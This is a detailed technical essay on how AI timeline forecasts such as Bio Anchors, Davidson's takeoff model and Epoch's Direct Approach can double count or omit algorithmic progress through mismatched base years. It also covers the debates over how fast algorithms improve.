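The tournament question about algorithms could easily have led to double counting. It asked how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier in 2024 and 2030 than in 2012, when researchers trained the image classifier AlexNet. The study Cotra relied on had already found a 44-fold improvement by 2019. Anyone who divided a 2020 requirement by the predicted gain since AlexNet would count that improvement twice. Hadshar and the institute avoided this by calculating a halving time from the difference between the 2024 and 2030 predictions, so the progress before 2024 cancelled out. They used that halving time for Cotra's projection from 2025 onwards.

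The superforecasters expected transformative AI to take longer than Cotra's model implied even with their numbers, so Hadshar warns against treating the output as their own view. The main comparison also left out Cotra's allowance for slower progress on transformative tasks, but adding a rough version of it changed the results very little.

John Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten describes, also replaces the old rate of algorithmic progress with a new one. The new rate is threefold a year, which implies a ninefold gain between 2020 and 2022, so if algorithms did improve ninefold, the forecast already includes that gain. A forecaster who applied Crox's rate from 2020 and then lowered the compute requirement because of Chinchilla would count the same progress twice.

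## Which base years published forecasts use

To check a published forecast for double counting or omission, a reader needs the base year of the compute requirement and the year in which the progress multiplier equals 1. Bio Anchors is easy to check because Cotra used 2020 for both. Later models are harder to check because their builders borrowed requirements from earlier work and described the same model in reports, on websites and in code, which don't always give the same years.

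A wrong year label on a compute estimate doesn't affect a forecast if the simulation itself uses matching years, but it can mislead anyone who later reuses the estimate.

### One requirement with two labels

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy puts the median requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. It also measures software progress relative to 2020, giving the example that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Epoch AI wrote the simulation and built a website for it, which uses 2022 as the base year. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI's announcement of the website, includes a set of results based on a lower distribution for the "2022 FLOP" that would automate all productive tasks. The website's results page gives the main requirement as about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

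Both labels describe the same simulation, since the report and the website list the same dates to a tenth of a year, including a median of 2043.3 and an 80th percentile of 2070.3. If Epoch had run the model once for a 2020 requirement and once for a 2022 requirement of the same size, the 2022 run would have given later dates. So at least one label is wrong or imprecise.

Most of the evidence suggests that software progress starts in 2022. The simulation begins in that year, and the website's input for the requirement is in FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If the software index equals 1 in 2022, a run's effective compute in that year equals its physical compute. Davidson's arithmetic fits this. He takes the largest run so far as 3×10²⁴ FLOP and describes a run 300 times larger as 10²⁷ effective FLOP, without adjusting for progress since 2020. This is weak support, because he was rounding to the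 nearest power of ten, and two years of progress at his slow rate would raise the figure only to 1.6×10²⁷.

Davidson sampled the requirement from the 2020 distribution in Bio Anchors. He added 1 OOM for his harder target and cut the probability that the requirement exceeds the evolution estimate from 10% to 4%. Neither change accounts for algorithmic progress, so the base year is still 2020 unless someone converted the distribution separately.

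Rounding makes it impossible to tell from the published figure whether anyone adjusted it to a later base year. At Davidson's rate, two years of progress reduce 10³⁶ FLOP only 1.7-fold, to 5.7×10³⁵, which still rounds to 10³⁶ at the nearest power of ten. The public code doesn't help much either. In Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users enter inputs in a spreadsheet, and the requirement is a parameter called "full_automation_requirement". The name doesn't include a year, so a user can enter a figure with any base year.

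If nobody converted the requirement and software starts in 2022, the model omits two years of progress, or 0.24 OOMs, and its dates are too late. Davidson's second simulation, with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, again gives the number of years each OOM is worth, this time for each percentile.

| Percentile | Date with median 10³⁶ | Date with median 10³¹ | Years per OOM | Too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
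| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 months |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 months |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 1.9 | 5.5 months |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 5.2 | 15 months |

These are approximations, since the two distributions may also differ in shape. The late percentiles move most because, in simulations that end late, spending on the largest run has reached its limit and effective compute grows slowly. The mismatch is small enough to ignore when planning for an early arrival, but it could make the 80th percentile more than a year too late.

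The omission hardly affects Davidson's main result, the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. His best guesses for the two thresholds are 10³² and 10³⁶ effective FLOP. A wrong base year makes both too high by the same factor, so they stay 4 OOMs apart. This time does depend a little on the requirement, since the median falls from 2.9 years to 1.7 when the requirement is 5 OOMs lower. At that rate, a change of 0.24 OOMs shifts the median by about three weeks.

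Davidson also estimates that running the finished system would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, and the year is uncertain here too. He calculates that developers could run about 10 trillion copies by the time they can train such a system, so the resulting factor of 1.7 would not make running it a bottleneck.

The mismatch would slightly distort Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors. For a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, he reports 2050 from Bio Anchors and 2044 from his own model. If his model uses the same requirement but counts progress only from 2022, including the omitted progress would move 2044 to about mid-2043 and widen the difference from six years to about six and a half.

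### What the experts' extra years do to the start date

Davidson's definition of "2020 algorithms" allows two to five years for experiments, so starting the software index in 2022 may be correct. If the experts of 2020 had two years and found everything the field found in that time, their methods would be the methods of 2022, and "2020 algorithms" and "2022 algorithms" would describe the same requirement.

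Given five years, the experts might find everything the field had found by 2025. A software index that starts in 2022 would then double count up to three years of progress. At Davidson's rate, three years of progress is a factor of 2.3 (0.36 OOMs), which would make the median date about eight months too early. The experts would probably find less than the whole field did, because the field has many researchers who contribute to new methods and see how other developers' models turn out. So the error lies between five and a half months too late and eight months too early, and it may well be close to zero.

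That range is an inference from Davidson's definition, because he doesn't state how much progress the experts would have made. The amount could differ between the top and bottom of the distribution. Someone training with 10⁴¹ FLOP would have more to learn from experiments than someone training with 10²⁸, because the larger run is much further from anything developers had tried.

The commenter who entered Barnett's 2022 requirements into the model made the nine-month error only if the software index starts in 2020, as the label in Davidson's report suggests. If it starts in 2022, the commenter's dates needed no correction.

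The documentation contains a larger discrepancy unrelated to algorithms. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the website, gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in the results. The text probably describes an earlier run. The gap of about two years between the median dates is roughly four times the effect of omitting progress from 2020 to 2022.

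### Faster growth with a new requirement

The rerun of Davidson's model that gave a date of about 2030 changed both the growth rates and the requirement. It started from the website's default scenario, which reached full automation of the economy around 2040. That is a few years earlier than Davidson's median, probably because the default lets developers make up for a smaller training run by running the finished AI for longer on each task. Davidson says this tradeoff shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years.

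In the original settings, effective compute grew by about 2.5 times a year. The rerun raised this to about 12 times, using Epoch AI's estimates that physical compute was growing four- to fivefold and that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. The model calculates the rate of algorithmic progress from the resources that developers put into software research, so a user can't enter a new rate directly. Each doubling of those resources produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The author kept this figure and made the resources grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3.

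| Change to the default scenario | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The author then assumed slower growth in compute and algorithms from 2025, because training runs would otherwise soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The resulting scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. So the faster growth rates account for only part of the difference from the original forecast.

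The new requirement was 2×10³² FLOP with a base year of 2022, almost 4 OOMs below the old one. The author estimated it from existing systems instead of converting the figure from Bio Anchors. The calculation started with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024 and trained with about 3×10²⁵ FLOP. Threefold algorithmic progress per year over two and a half years multiplies that by about 16, giving about 5×10²⁶ effective FLOP measured against 2022 algorithms. The author put OpenAI's o1 at about 10²⁷ using a rougher method based on prices.

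Finally, the author judged how far such systems were from full automation, guessing that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about 6 OOMs of effective compute. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP at 2.5%, this puts full automation at about 2×10³² FLOP.

This procedure avoids double counting because the progress made from 2022 to 2024 enters both sides of the comparison. Let C(t) be the physical compute of the largest run in year t, and G the factor by which effective compute still had to grow after 2024. The new requirement is:

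R(2022) = C(2024) × M(2022, 2024) × G

Transformative AI becomes affordable when C(t) × M(2022, t) exceeds R(2022). Dividing both sides by M(2022, 2024) leaves:

C(t) × M(2024, t) > C(2024) × G

The multiplier for 2022 to 2024 cancels out, so the date depends on the size of the 2024 systems, the remaining distance and the progress made after 2024. A forecaster who thought algorithms had improved fivefold a year from 2022 to 2024 would get the same date if the simulation also used that rate for those years.

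Leaving out the factor of 16 would have broken the cancellation, because the requirement would have been stated with mid-2024 algorithms while the multiplier still started in 2022. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that overlap of two and a half years would have made the date a little over a year too early.

The step in the table that changes only the growth rates is less secure, because the author kept the old figure of 10³⁶ FLOP and its 2022 label. If that figure still had a base year of 2020, the calculation left out two years of algorithmic progress. This omission grew from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of nine because the author now assumed threefold progress a year. Even if effective compute were still growing twelvefold a year at the crossing, the "late 2034" date would be almost 11 months too late, and the error would be larger if spending had stopped rising quickly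 by then. The final forecast avoids this problem because the author also replaced the requirement.

A larger source of error in the new requirement is the guess about how many research tasks the systems of 2024 could automate. If they could automate only 1%, the author calculates that full automation would need 5×10³² FLOP instead of 2×10³². This 2.5-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between 2022 and 2023 algorithms, and the author describes the guess as hard to ground in data.

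### A 2022 law in a 2023 model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecast has labels for both 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI took the requirement from the 2022 Chinchilla law, and a footnote describes the result as the FLOP needed "with 2023 algorithms". The specification in the appendix starts algorithmic progress in 2022. In each simulated history, the multiplier in year t is:

A(t) = 10^(r × (t − 2022))

Here r is the yearly progress in orders of magnitude, and a separate formula slows the growth as the multiplier approaches its limit. The multiplier equals 1 in 2022. With the appendix's median r of 0.37, it rises to 2.3 in 2023, so that year's largest run, about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute, counts as 5.7×10²⁵ effective FLOP.

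If the requirement's base year is 2022, adjusting the 2023 run for one year of better algorithms is correct. If the base year is 2023, as stated in the footnote, the run should not be adjusted, and the model counts one year of progress twice.

How far the forecast could shift, in months, depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and Epoch gives two baseline rates. The appendix gives a median of 0.55 OOMs a year, and the main text gives 0.4. The staff's adjustment for transformative models multiplies the baseline by a median of 0.66, which lowers these rates to about 0.37 and 0.27.

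The higher rate is probably left over from an earlier version of the model. The appendix distribution implies an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOMs a year for the baseline. This is exactly the interval that Epoch took from a staff poll and replaced in July 2023, according to its list of updates. The spending growth in the appendix also matches an older interval, 34% to 91% a year, that Epoch replaced in October 2023. These matches are circumstantial, but they suggest that Epoch revised the model and the main text without updating the appendix.

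The table gives the effect on the date for both rates, assuming physical compute grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier example.

| Requirement's base year | Multiplier starts | At 0.27 OOMs a year | At 0.37 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from the law | 2022 | No error | No error |
| 2023, from the footnote | 2022 | 3 months too early | 4 months too early |
| 2022, from the law | 2023 | 3 months too late | 4 months too late |

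The last row applies if the working code, unlike the appendix, starts the multiplier in 2023. This is possible because the appendix contains old values. Either way, the correct base year is 2022, the year of the law's training recipe, so the appendix has the right base year and the footnote is off by a year.

Epoch's model gives a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2029 and 57% by 2030, so a one-year shift changes the probability by about seven percentage points at that stage. Moving the date by three or four months changes the probability by 2030 by only about two points. The choice between the two rates matters more, because progress at 0.37 OOMs a year from 2022 to 2029 adds 0.7 OOMs more than progress at 0.27, which shifts the date by about nine months.

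The mismatch would shift the forecast date more in simulations that end later. Epoch caps spending on a training run at a share of gross world product with a median of about 0.14%, or roughly $165 billion. If spending triples each year, as in the main text, it reaches that cap around 2030. After that, physical compute grows mainly because chips improve. If that adds 0.2 OOMs a year, counting one year of algorithmic progress twice moves the date by seven or eight months.

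Epoch defines the limit on algorithmic progress as the largest possible improvement relative to 2023, with a median of about 5.2 OOMs, but the appendix applies it to a multiplier that starts in 2022. If the requirement has a base year of 2022, the limit should be higher by one year of progress. The mistake affects only simulations in which algorithms have nearly stopped improving, which at these rates happens in the late 2030s or later. Developers would then have to make up 0.27 to 0.37 OOMs with physical compute alone, which at 0.2 OOMs a year makes those dates one to two years too late. If the requirement has a base year of 2023, the limit is correct but the multiplier starts in the wrong year, so neither base year makes the whole model consistent.

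A possible copying error would have about the same effect on the forecast as the year label. Epoch's post gives 306 as the central value of A, the constant for model size in the Chinchilla law, but Hoffmann and colleagues published 406.4. With 306, the run that reaches a given loss with the least compute needs a model with only 43% as many parameters ((306 ÷ 406.4)^(1/0.34)), so the compute requirement falls 2.3-fold. Epoch then shifts all its requirements towards 10²⁵ FLOP, which reduces the difference to about 1.8-fold. If the simulation uses 306, the forecast is about three months too early, but 306 may equally be a misprint that isn't in the code.

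### Models with feedback

In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, an economic model in which investment pays for the compute that trains and runs AI systems, the systems automate tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. According to the GATE documentation, capabilities in the model improve only through more physical computation and better algorithms. These are the two components of effective compute, so the effective compute needed to automate a given share of tasks must have a base year, as Davidson's requirement does. The documentation refers readers to a technical paper for the reasoning behind each parameter value, so that paper is the place to look for the year.

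A base-year error could shift the forecast date more in a model like GATE than in one with fixed growth rates. With fixed growth at recent rates, a one-year overlap makes the date about five months too early. In GATE, earlier automation would also raise output sooner, and investors who expected this might spend more in advance. Both effects would make the date even earlier, by an amount that depends on how strongly investment responds.

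A user can measure how much the base year matters in GATE by multiplying the compute requirement by one year of algorithmic progress, running the model again and comparing the forecast dates. If the date moves by a few months in the expected direction, that shift is the effect of the base year. If it moves by many years or in the wrong direction, the optimisation has probably failed. Epoch warns that GATE sometimes fails to find the best investment path, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether an odd result persists.

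Epoch says GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative results and don't represent Epoch's own forecasts. A mismatch of a year or two would therefore matter less to someone using GATE to study how automation affects growth than to someone quoting an arrival date from it.

### How the mismatches compare

The published models contain inconsistent labels, but the checks found no median date that was wrong by more than a few months as a result. The table gives the plausible range for each model.

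| Model | Requirement's base year | Multiplier starts | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | 2020 | None |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 2020 in the report, 2022 on the website | Probably 2022 | From 5.5 months too late to 8 months too early |
| Rerun with faster growth | 2022 | 2022 | None |
| Direct Approach forecast | 2022 by its method, 2023 in a footnote | 2022 in the appendix | Probably none, at most 4 months |

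Other choices in the same models matter much more. Davidson says a more aggressive assumption about the pace of software progress would bring his dates forward by two to five years, at least four times the effect of omitting two years of progress. In the rerun, the new requirement alone moved the date by eight years.

The effects are small partly because Davidson and Epoch used slow rates of algorithmic progress and the conflicting base years are close together. Someone who reuses their numbers may assume faster progress or combine years that are further apart.

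The input spreadsheet for Davidson's simulation probably gives the compute requirement precisely enough to show whether the median is close to 10³⁶ FLOP or to 5.7×10³⁵ FLOP. If the model is meant to use 2022 algorithms, the lower figure would mean that the Bio Anchors estimate had been converted to that base year, and the higher figure would mean that it had not.

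## When progress is not a single multiplier

To convert a compute requirement from one base year to another, a forecaster divides it by a single number. If algorithms improve threefold a year, for example, the forecaster divides a 2020 requirement by nine to get the 2022 requirement. This assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, from a small experiment to a run large enough for transformative AI. It also assumes that researchers have measured the kind of progress relevant to the forecast. Recent work gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

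### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained small models of both kinds on the same web text. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a formula that relates loss to training compute C:

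loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^k

The constant 1.9 is the floor set by the unpredictability of the text. The exponent k is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so a tenfold increase in compute closes 19% of the Transformer's gap to the floor and 14% of the LSTM's. The Transformer's advantage therefore widens as runs get larger. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version of the paper raises the 6.3 to 7.9.

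When the researchers extended the fitted lines to 2×10²³ FLOP, the total gain over the LSTM was more than 20,000-fold. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla split of compute between parameters and tokens contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from several small changes to the Transformer and from mixture-of-experts designs, for which the researchers estimate a twofold gain based on other studies.

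The 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated across more than six OOMs, since the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain up to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The revised version's main estimate is 3,360-fold. The experiments are better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than of how large it is in a frontier run.

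If savings depend on scale, the progress multiplier needs a third input, the size of the run. The conversion becomes:

R(t) = R(b) ÷ M(b, t, R(b))

The forecaster has to use the multiplier that applies to a training run as large as the compute requirement. A multiplier measured on models trained with a millionth of that compute may be wrong even if its start and end years are both right.

### The 2020 to 2022 gain in a much larger run

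No developer was still building frontier language models from LSTMs in 2020, so that switch doesn't affect the progress made between 2020 and 2022, but the better split of compute does. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the better split saves at any scale, assuming that the Chinchilla law is true and that a developer would otherwise split compute exactly as Kaplan's 2020 law advises. Under these assumptions, the saving in large runs grows roughly with the square root of compute.

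Developers did not follow Kaplan's advice closely. For a run the size of GPT-3, the formula recommends about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. The gain therefore depends on what developers with 2020 methods would have done in a run far larger than any they had tried. The table shows two possibilities. In each pair, the lower figure uses Epoch's refitted constants for the Chinchilla law and the higher one uses the published constants.

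| With 2020 methods, developers would | Saving at GPT-3's size | Saving at 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Keep GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter | 1.6× to 3.0× | 1.5× to 5.2× |
| Follow Kaplan's advice exactly | 5.5× to 11× | 240× to 1,150× |

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP is about 20 times the size of Grok 4's. If developers had kept GPT-3's ratio of data to parameters, the saving at that size would be close to the saving for GPT-3. If they had followed Kaplan's advice, the better split alone would save more than two orders of magnitude of compute. In that case, a forecaster who used the ninefold figure to convert a 2020 requirement of this kind would get a figure 27 to 128 times too high. At the growth rates in the illustrative calculation, the forecast date would be 1.2 to 1.8 years too late.

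The Kaplan row is unlikely to describe real behaviour. It implies a model with a quadrillion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or one token for every 600 parameters, and a developer spending that much would probably have tested the ratio first. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests roughly this happened: the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and researchers found it soon after that. Ho and colleagues also estimate the saving from the Chinchilla split at only two- to fourfold for frontier models. Still, the table shows that scale can change an overlap by a factor of hundreds, depending on how the forecaster defines "2020 algorithms".

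### Progress relative to an older algorithm

Scale-dependent savings also affect the projection after the base year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithm but increasing amounts of training compute. Measured against LSTMs, the algorithm appears to become about 63% more efficient every year, because its advantage over them grows with scale. Its advantage over ordinary dense Transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against them is zero.

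Byrnes thinks this explains much of the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues reported in 2024. He argues that if developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, the method would still show further algorithmic progress. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to architectures and training algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

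One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that the method has this flaw, because Ho and colleagues had data on many models after 2018, with different dates and different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the reader argued, the statistics should show no progress. The reader added that dates and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their formula in which the scaling exponents change over time. These fitted about as well as the version they chose, so the data aren't enough to settle the question.

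The dispute matters even to a forecaster who has matched the base years correctly. A requirement calculated from the Chinchilla law already assumes a Transformer, with a Transformer's exponents, at every scale. If part of the threefold yearly rate comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, the forecaster counts that advantage twice, once in the requirement and again in each year of the projection. The error grows as the projection gets longer.

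If the true rate of algorithmic progress after 2022 is Byrnes's 30% a year and the rest of the illustrative calculation is unchanged, effective compute reaches the requirement in late 2032 instead of mid-2029. This shift is about four times as large as the one caused by a two-year overlap. The shift is probably an upper estimate, because Byrnes's 30% excludes better data and post-training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence against inferring future progress from past progress.

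### How researchers measure the rate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on one of three standard text datasets. About 230 had enough information to use. They fitted the Chinchilla formula with an added time trend, so a model counted as evidence of progress if it predicted text better than its size and training data would suggest. The eight-month halving time comes from this fit and covers only pretraining.

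The time trend treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimate, because developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, some of the algorithms' effect is attributed to data, and progress is underestimated. Progress is overestimated if developers with better algorithms use less data.

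Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from the study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between hidden algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

Whitfill compared exponents to get a rough idea of the actual bias. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed, including the Chinchilla study, find a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The measured rate of progress is the time trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent that is nine times too small makes the logarithmic rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole threefold rate, algorithms would improve by only 13% a year. Progress from 2020 to 2022 would be 1.3-fold, and counting it twice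 would move the forecast by less than two months. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data.

In his 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because studies with different methods keep finding it. Some of these studies measure how quickly training compute fell among models that reached the same level of capability. They rely on a handful of models at each level, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, progress would be more than 200 million-fold in a year.

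Ho finds simpler comparisons more convincing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the set of exam-like questions. From the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, he estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. These comparisons include gains from better data, which the 2024 study mostly left out because it tested models on fixed collections of text.

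### Algorithms, data and post-training

A forecaster has to separate the kinds of progress to know how much of the measured progress a compute requirement already includes. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data produced most of the gains people attribute to algorithms. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including reinforcement learning, new architectures from DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, an optimiser that is starting to replace AdamW.

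*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that separated model improvements from data improvements. The model improvements, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, included new optimisers and ways of encoding word order. The data improvements ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. On what the article calls a naive reading of the result, data engineering drove most progress from 2019 to 2024 and work on models mattered much less.

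Estimates of the gain from better data vary. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of common web datasets in which most were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset.

A compute requirement based on the 2022 Chinchilla law already reflects the law's training recipe, including its architecture, optimiser and split of compute between model size and training data, but not post-training. The table lists three other sources of measured progress.

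| Kind of progress | Already in the requirement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Partly | The models learned from MassiveText, but the law measures only text prediction |
| Distillation | No | It requires a larger model that someone has already trained |
| Higher chip utilisation | No | The law counts FLOP performed, however long they take |

Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year covers all training, including post-training. A forecaster who applies it from 2020 to a 2022 requirement credits algorithms with a hundredfold gain in two years, but only part of that gain is double counted. If pretraining improved threefold a year, the overlap is ninefold. The remaining elevenfold was never part of the requirement. At these rates, counting the ninefold gain twice moves the forecast date by about seven months, compared with 1.2 years if the whole hundredfold gain overlapped.

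Crediting the elevenfold gain is still questionable. Post-training played a small part in language models before 2022, and Ho says he is unsure how fast progress was before its recent rise. A forecaster who applies today's rate to those years may credit gains that did not happen. That mistake also makes the forecast date too early, but the way to correct it is to use a lower rate for those years.

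Chip utilisation can cause a different kind of double counting. Byrnes describes a developer whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, communication between them lowers this to 40%, and engineers work to bring it back to 60%. If a forecaster's projection of physical compute assumes 60% throughout and the forecaster also counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, the forecaster counts it twice. This can happen even when the base years match, because both factors contain the same gain in the same year. One reader collected published figures for large training runs and found utilisation of 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Engineers have mostly been keeping up with larger clusters, and a long-run projection can leave these gains out of the multiplier.

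### Catching up with an old model

Some estimates measure how much less compute it now takes to match an existing model. A forecast of transformative AI depends on how much less compute it takes to train a model more capable than any so far. Compute requirements can fall much faster for matching an existing model because developers can learn from it.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is the clearest example of progress that is not a single multiplier. Ho describes DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model gives a saving of about 33-fold, but including the compute that trained the teacher brings the total to 103% of BERT's. A developer can't use distillation to get the first transformative model for a thirtieth of the compute, because there would be no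 transformative model for it to imitate.

The price of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, and Byrnes attributes most of this to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should give a one-time gain when developers adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher model produces a better student model of the same size. Each year, developers can therefore match last year's small model with a smaller one, so the price of a given quality keeps falling.

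He also examined nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from engineering that makes fuller use of it, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Treating the whole 600-fold saving as algorithmic progress would give 2.5-fold a year and count cheaper hardware twice.

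Another reader thought catch-up progress was very fast in early 2026 but slower a few years before. If so, a catch-up rate estimated from recent models overstates the gain from 2020 to 2022 even more than it overstates frontier progress now.

### Whether yearly gains multiply

A forecast that applies threefold progress a year for seven years assumes that the gains multiply, to about 2,200-fold in total. Byrnes makes a similar calculation from a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Seven years at that pace gives about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for models that have all been Transformers. Amodei also cited a 2020 paper by his team that put the gain at about 1.68-fold a year. A reader replied that Amodei meant fourfold only as the current rate. Byrnes partly accepted the correction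 but still reads Amodei's account as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold.

A forum commenter makes a more general objection with an analogy. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, it doesn't have a thousand times as much fruit. Similarly, the commenter argues, many algorithmic gains apply only to the models and tests of their time. Better filtering of web text, for example, may stop helping once a larger model needs all the text it can get.

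The reply was that the best-known improvements, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla split, have kept working at larger scales. The commenter agreed that some gains compound but thought they were modest, and cited a comparison in which six years of changes to the original dense Transformer had made it about five times as efficient. That is 31% a year, close to Byrnes's estimate. The other side pointed to comparisons in Ho and colleagues' paper showing gains of about fourfold a year, but each covered only a year or two.

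Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains multiply by reversing four changes to the Transformer. Reversing them one at a time and multiplying the results predicted a combined gain of 3.4-fold. Reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.3-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Multiplying separately published improvements can therefore exaggerate the total.

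Their study covers progress only up to 2023, and one of its researchers pointed out to Byrnes's readers that it leaves out later advances such as Muon and reinforcement learning. Another reader listed 15 untested changes in recent Chinese models and estimated that Muon alone is worth about 2x. Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain since 2018 from 3–5x to as much as 10x.

If gains don't fully multiply, the resulting error is separate from double counting by base year, which inflates the estimate once, by a fixed factor. Suppose a forecaster assumes threefold progress a year but only twofold carries over to the next generation of models. By mid-2029, a multiplier that correctly starts in 2022 would be about 20 times too large. This error would exceed the ninefold overlap from double counting and keep growing.

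### The range a forecaster can subtract

A forecaster with a 2022 requirement doesn't need to estimate progress from 2020 to 2022, because starting the multiplier in 2022 avoids the overlap whatever its size. Someone correcting another person's double-counted forecast can remove the exact factor that person applied for those years. An estimate of the true gain is needed only to convert a requirement from one base year to another, as when pooling estimates from different years.

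The table shows several estimates of the pretraining gain from 2020 to 2022 and how far each would move the forecast if someone counted it twice or left it out. Physical compute grows fivefold a year in every row, and later algorithmic progress continues at the yearly rate shown.

| Basis for the estimate | Gain, 2020 to 2022 | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, with Whitfill's ninefold correction to the rate | 1.3× | Under 2 months |
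| 30% a year, plus the better split | 2.5× to 9× | 6 to 14 months |
| 3× a year | 9× | 10 months |
| Halving every 4.5 months, the fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 40× | 13 months |

The second row uses the savings that a developer who kept GPT-3's ratio would get from the better split at 10²⁸ FLOP. Its shifts are long relative to the size of the gain because algorithmic progress is slower afterwards, so physical compute has to make up more of the error.

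A range of 2.5-fold to 40-fold is reasonable for the conversion. It leaves out Whitfill's correction, which he offers only as a first pass, and the savings of several hundredfold that depend on developers following Kaplan's advice at any scale. The range's logarithmic midpoint is tenfold, so the ninefold figure is a fair central estimate, although the arguments about scale and LSTMs support a value in the lower half of the range.

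With this range, the pooled average of Barnett's and Davidson's estimates is between 10³⁴·⁴ and 10³⁵·¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The unconverted average, 10³⁴·²⁵, is still too low, but only slightly if Whitfill's correction is right.
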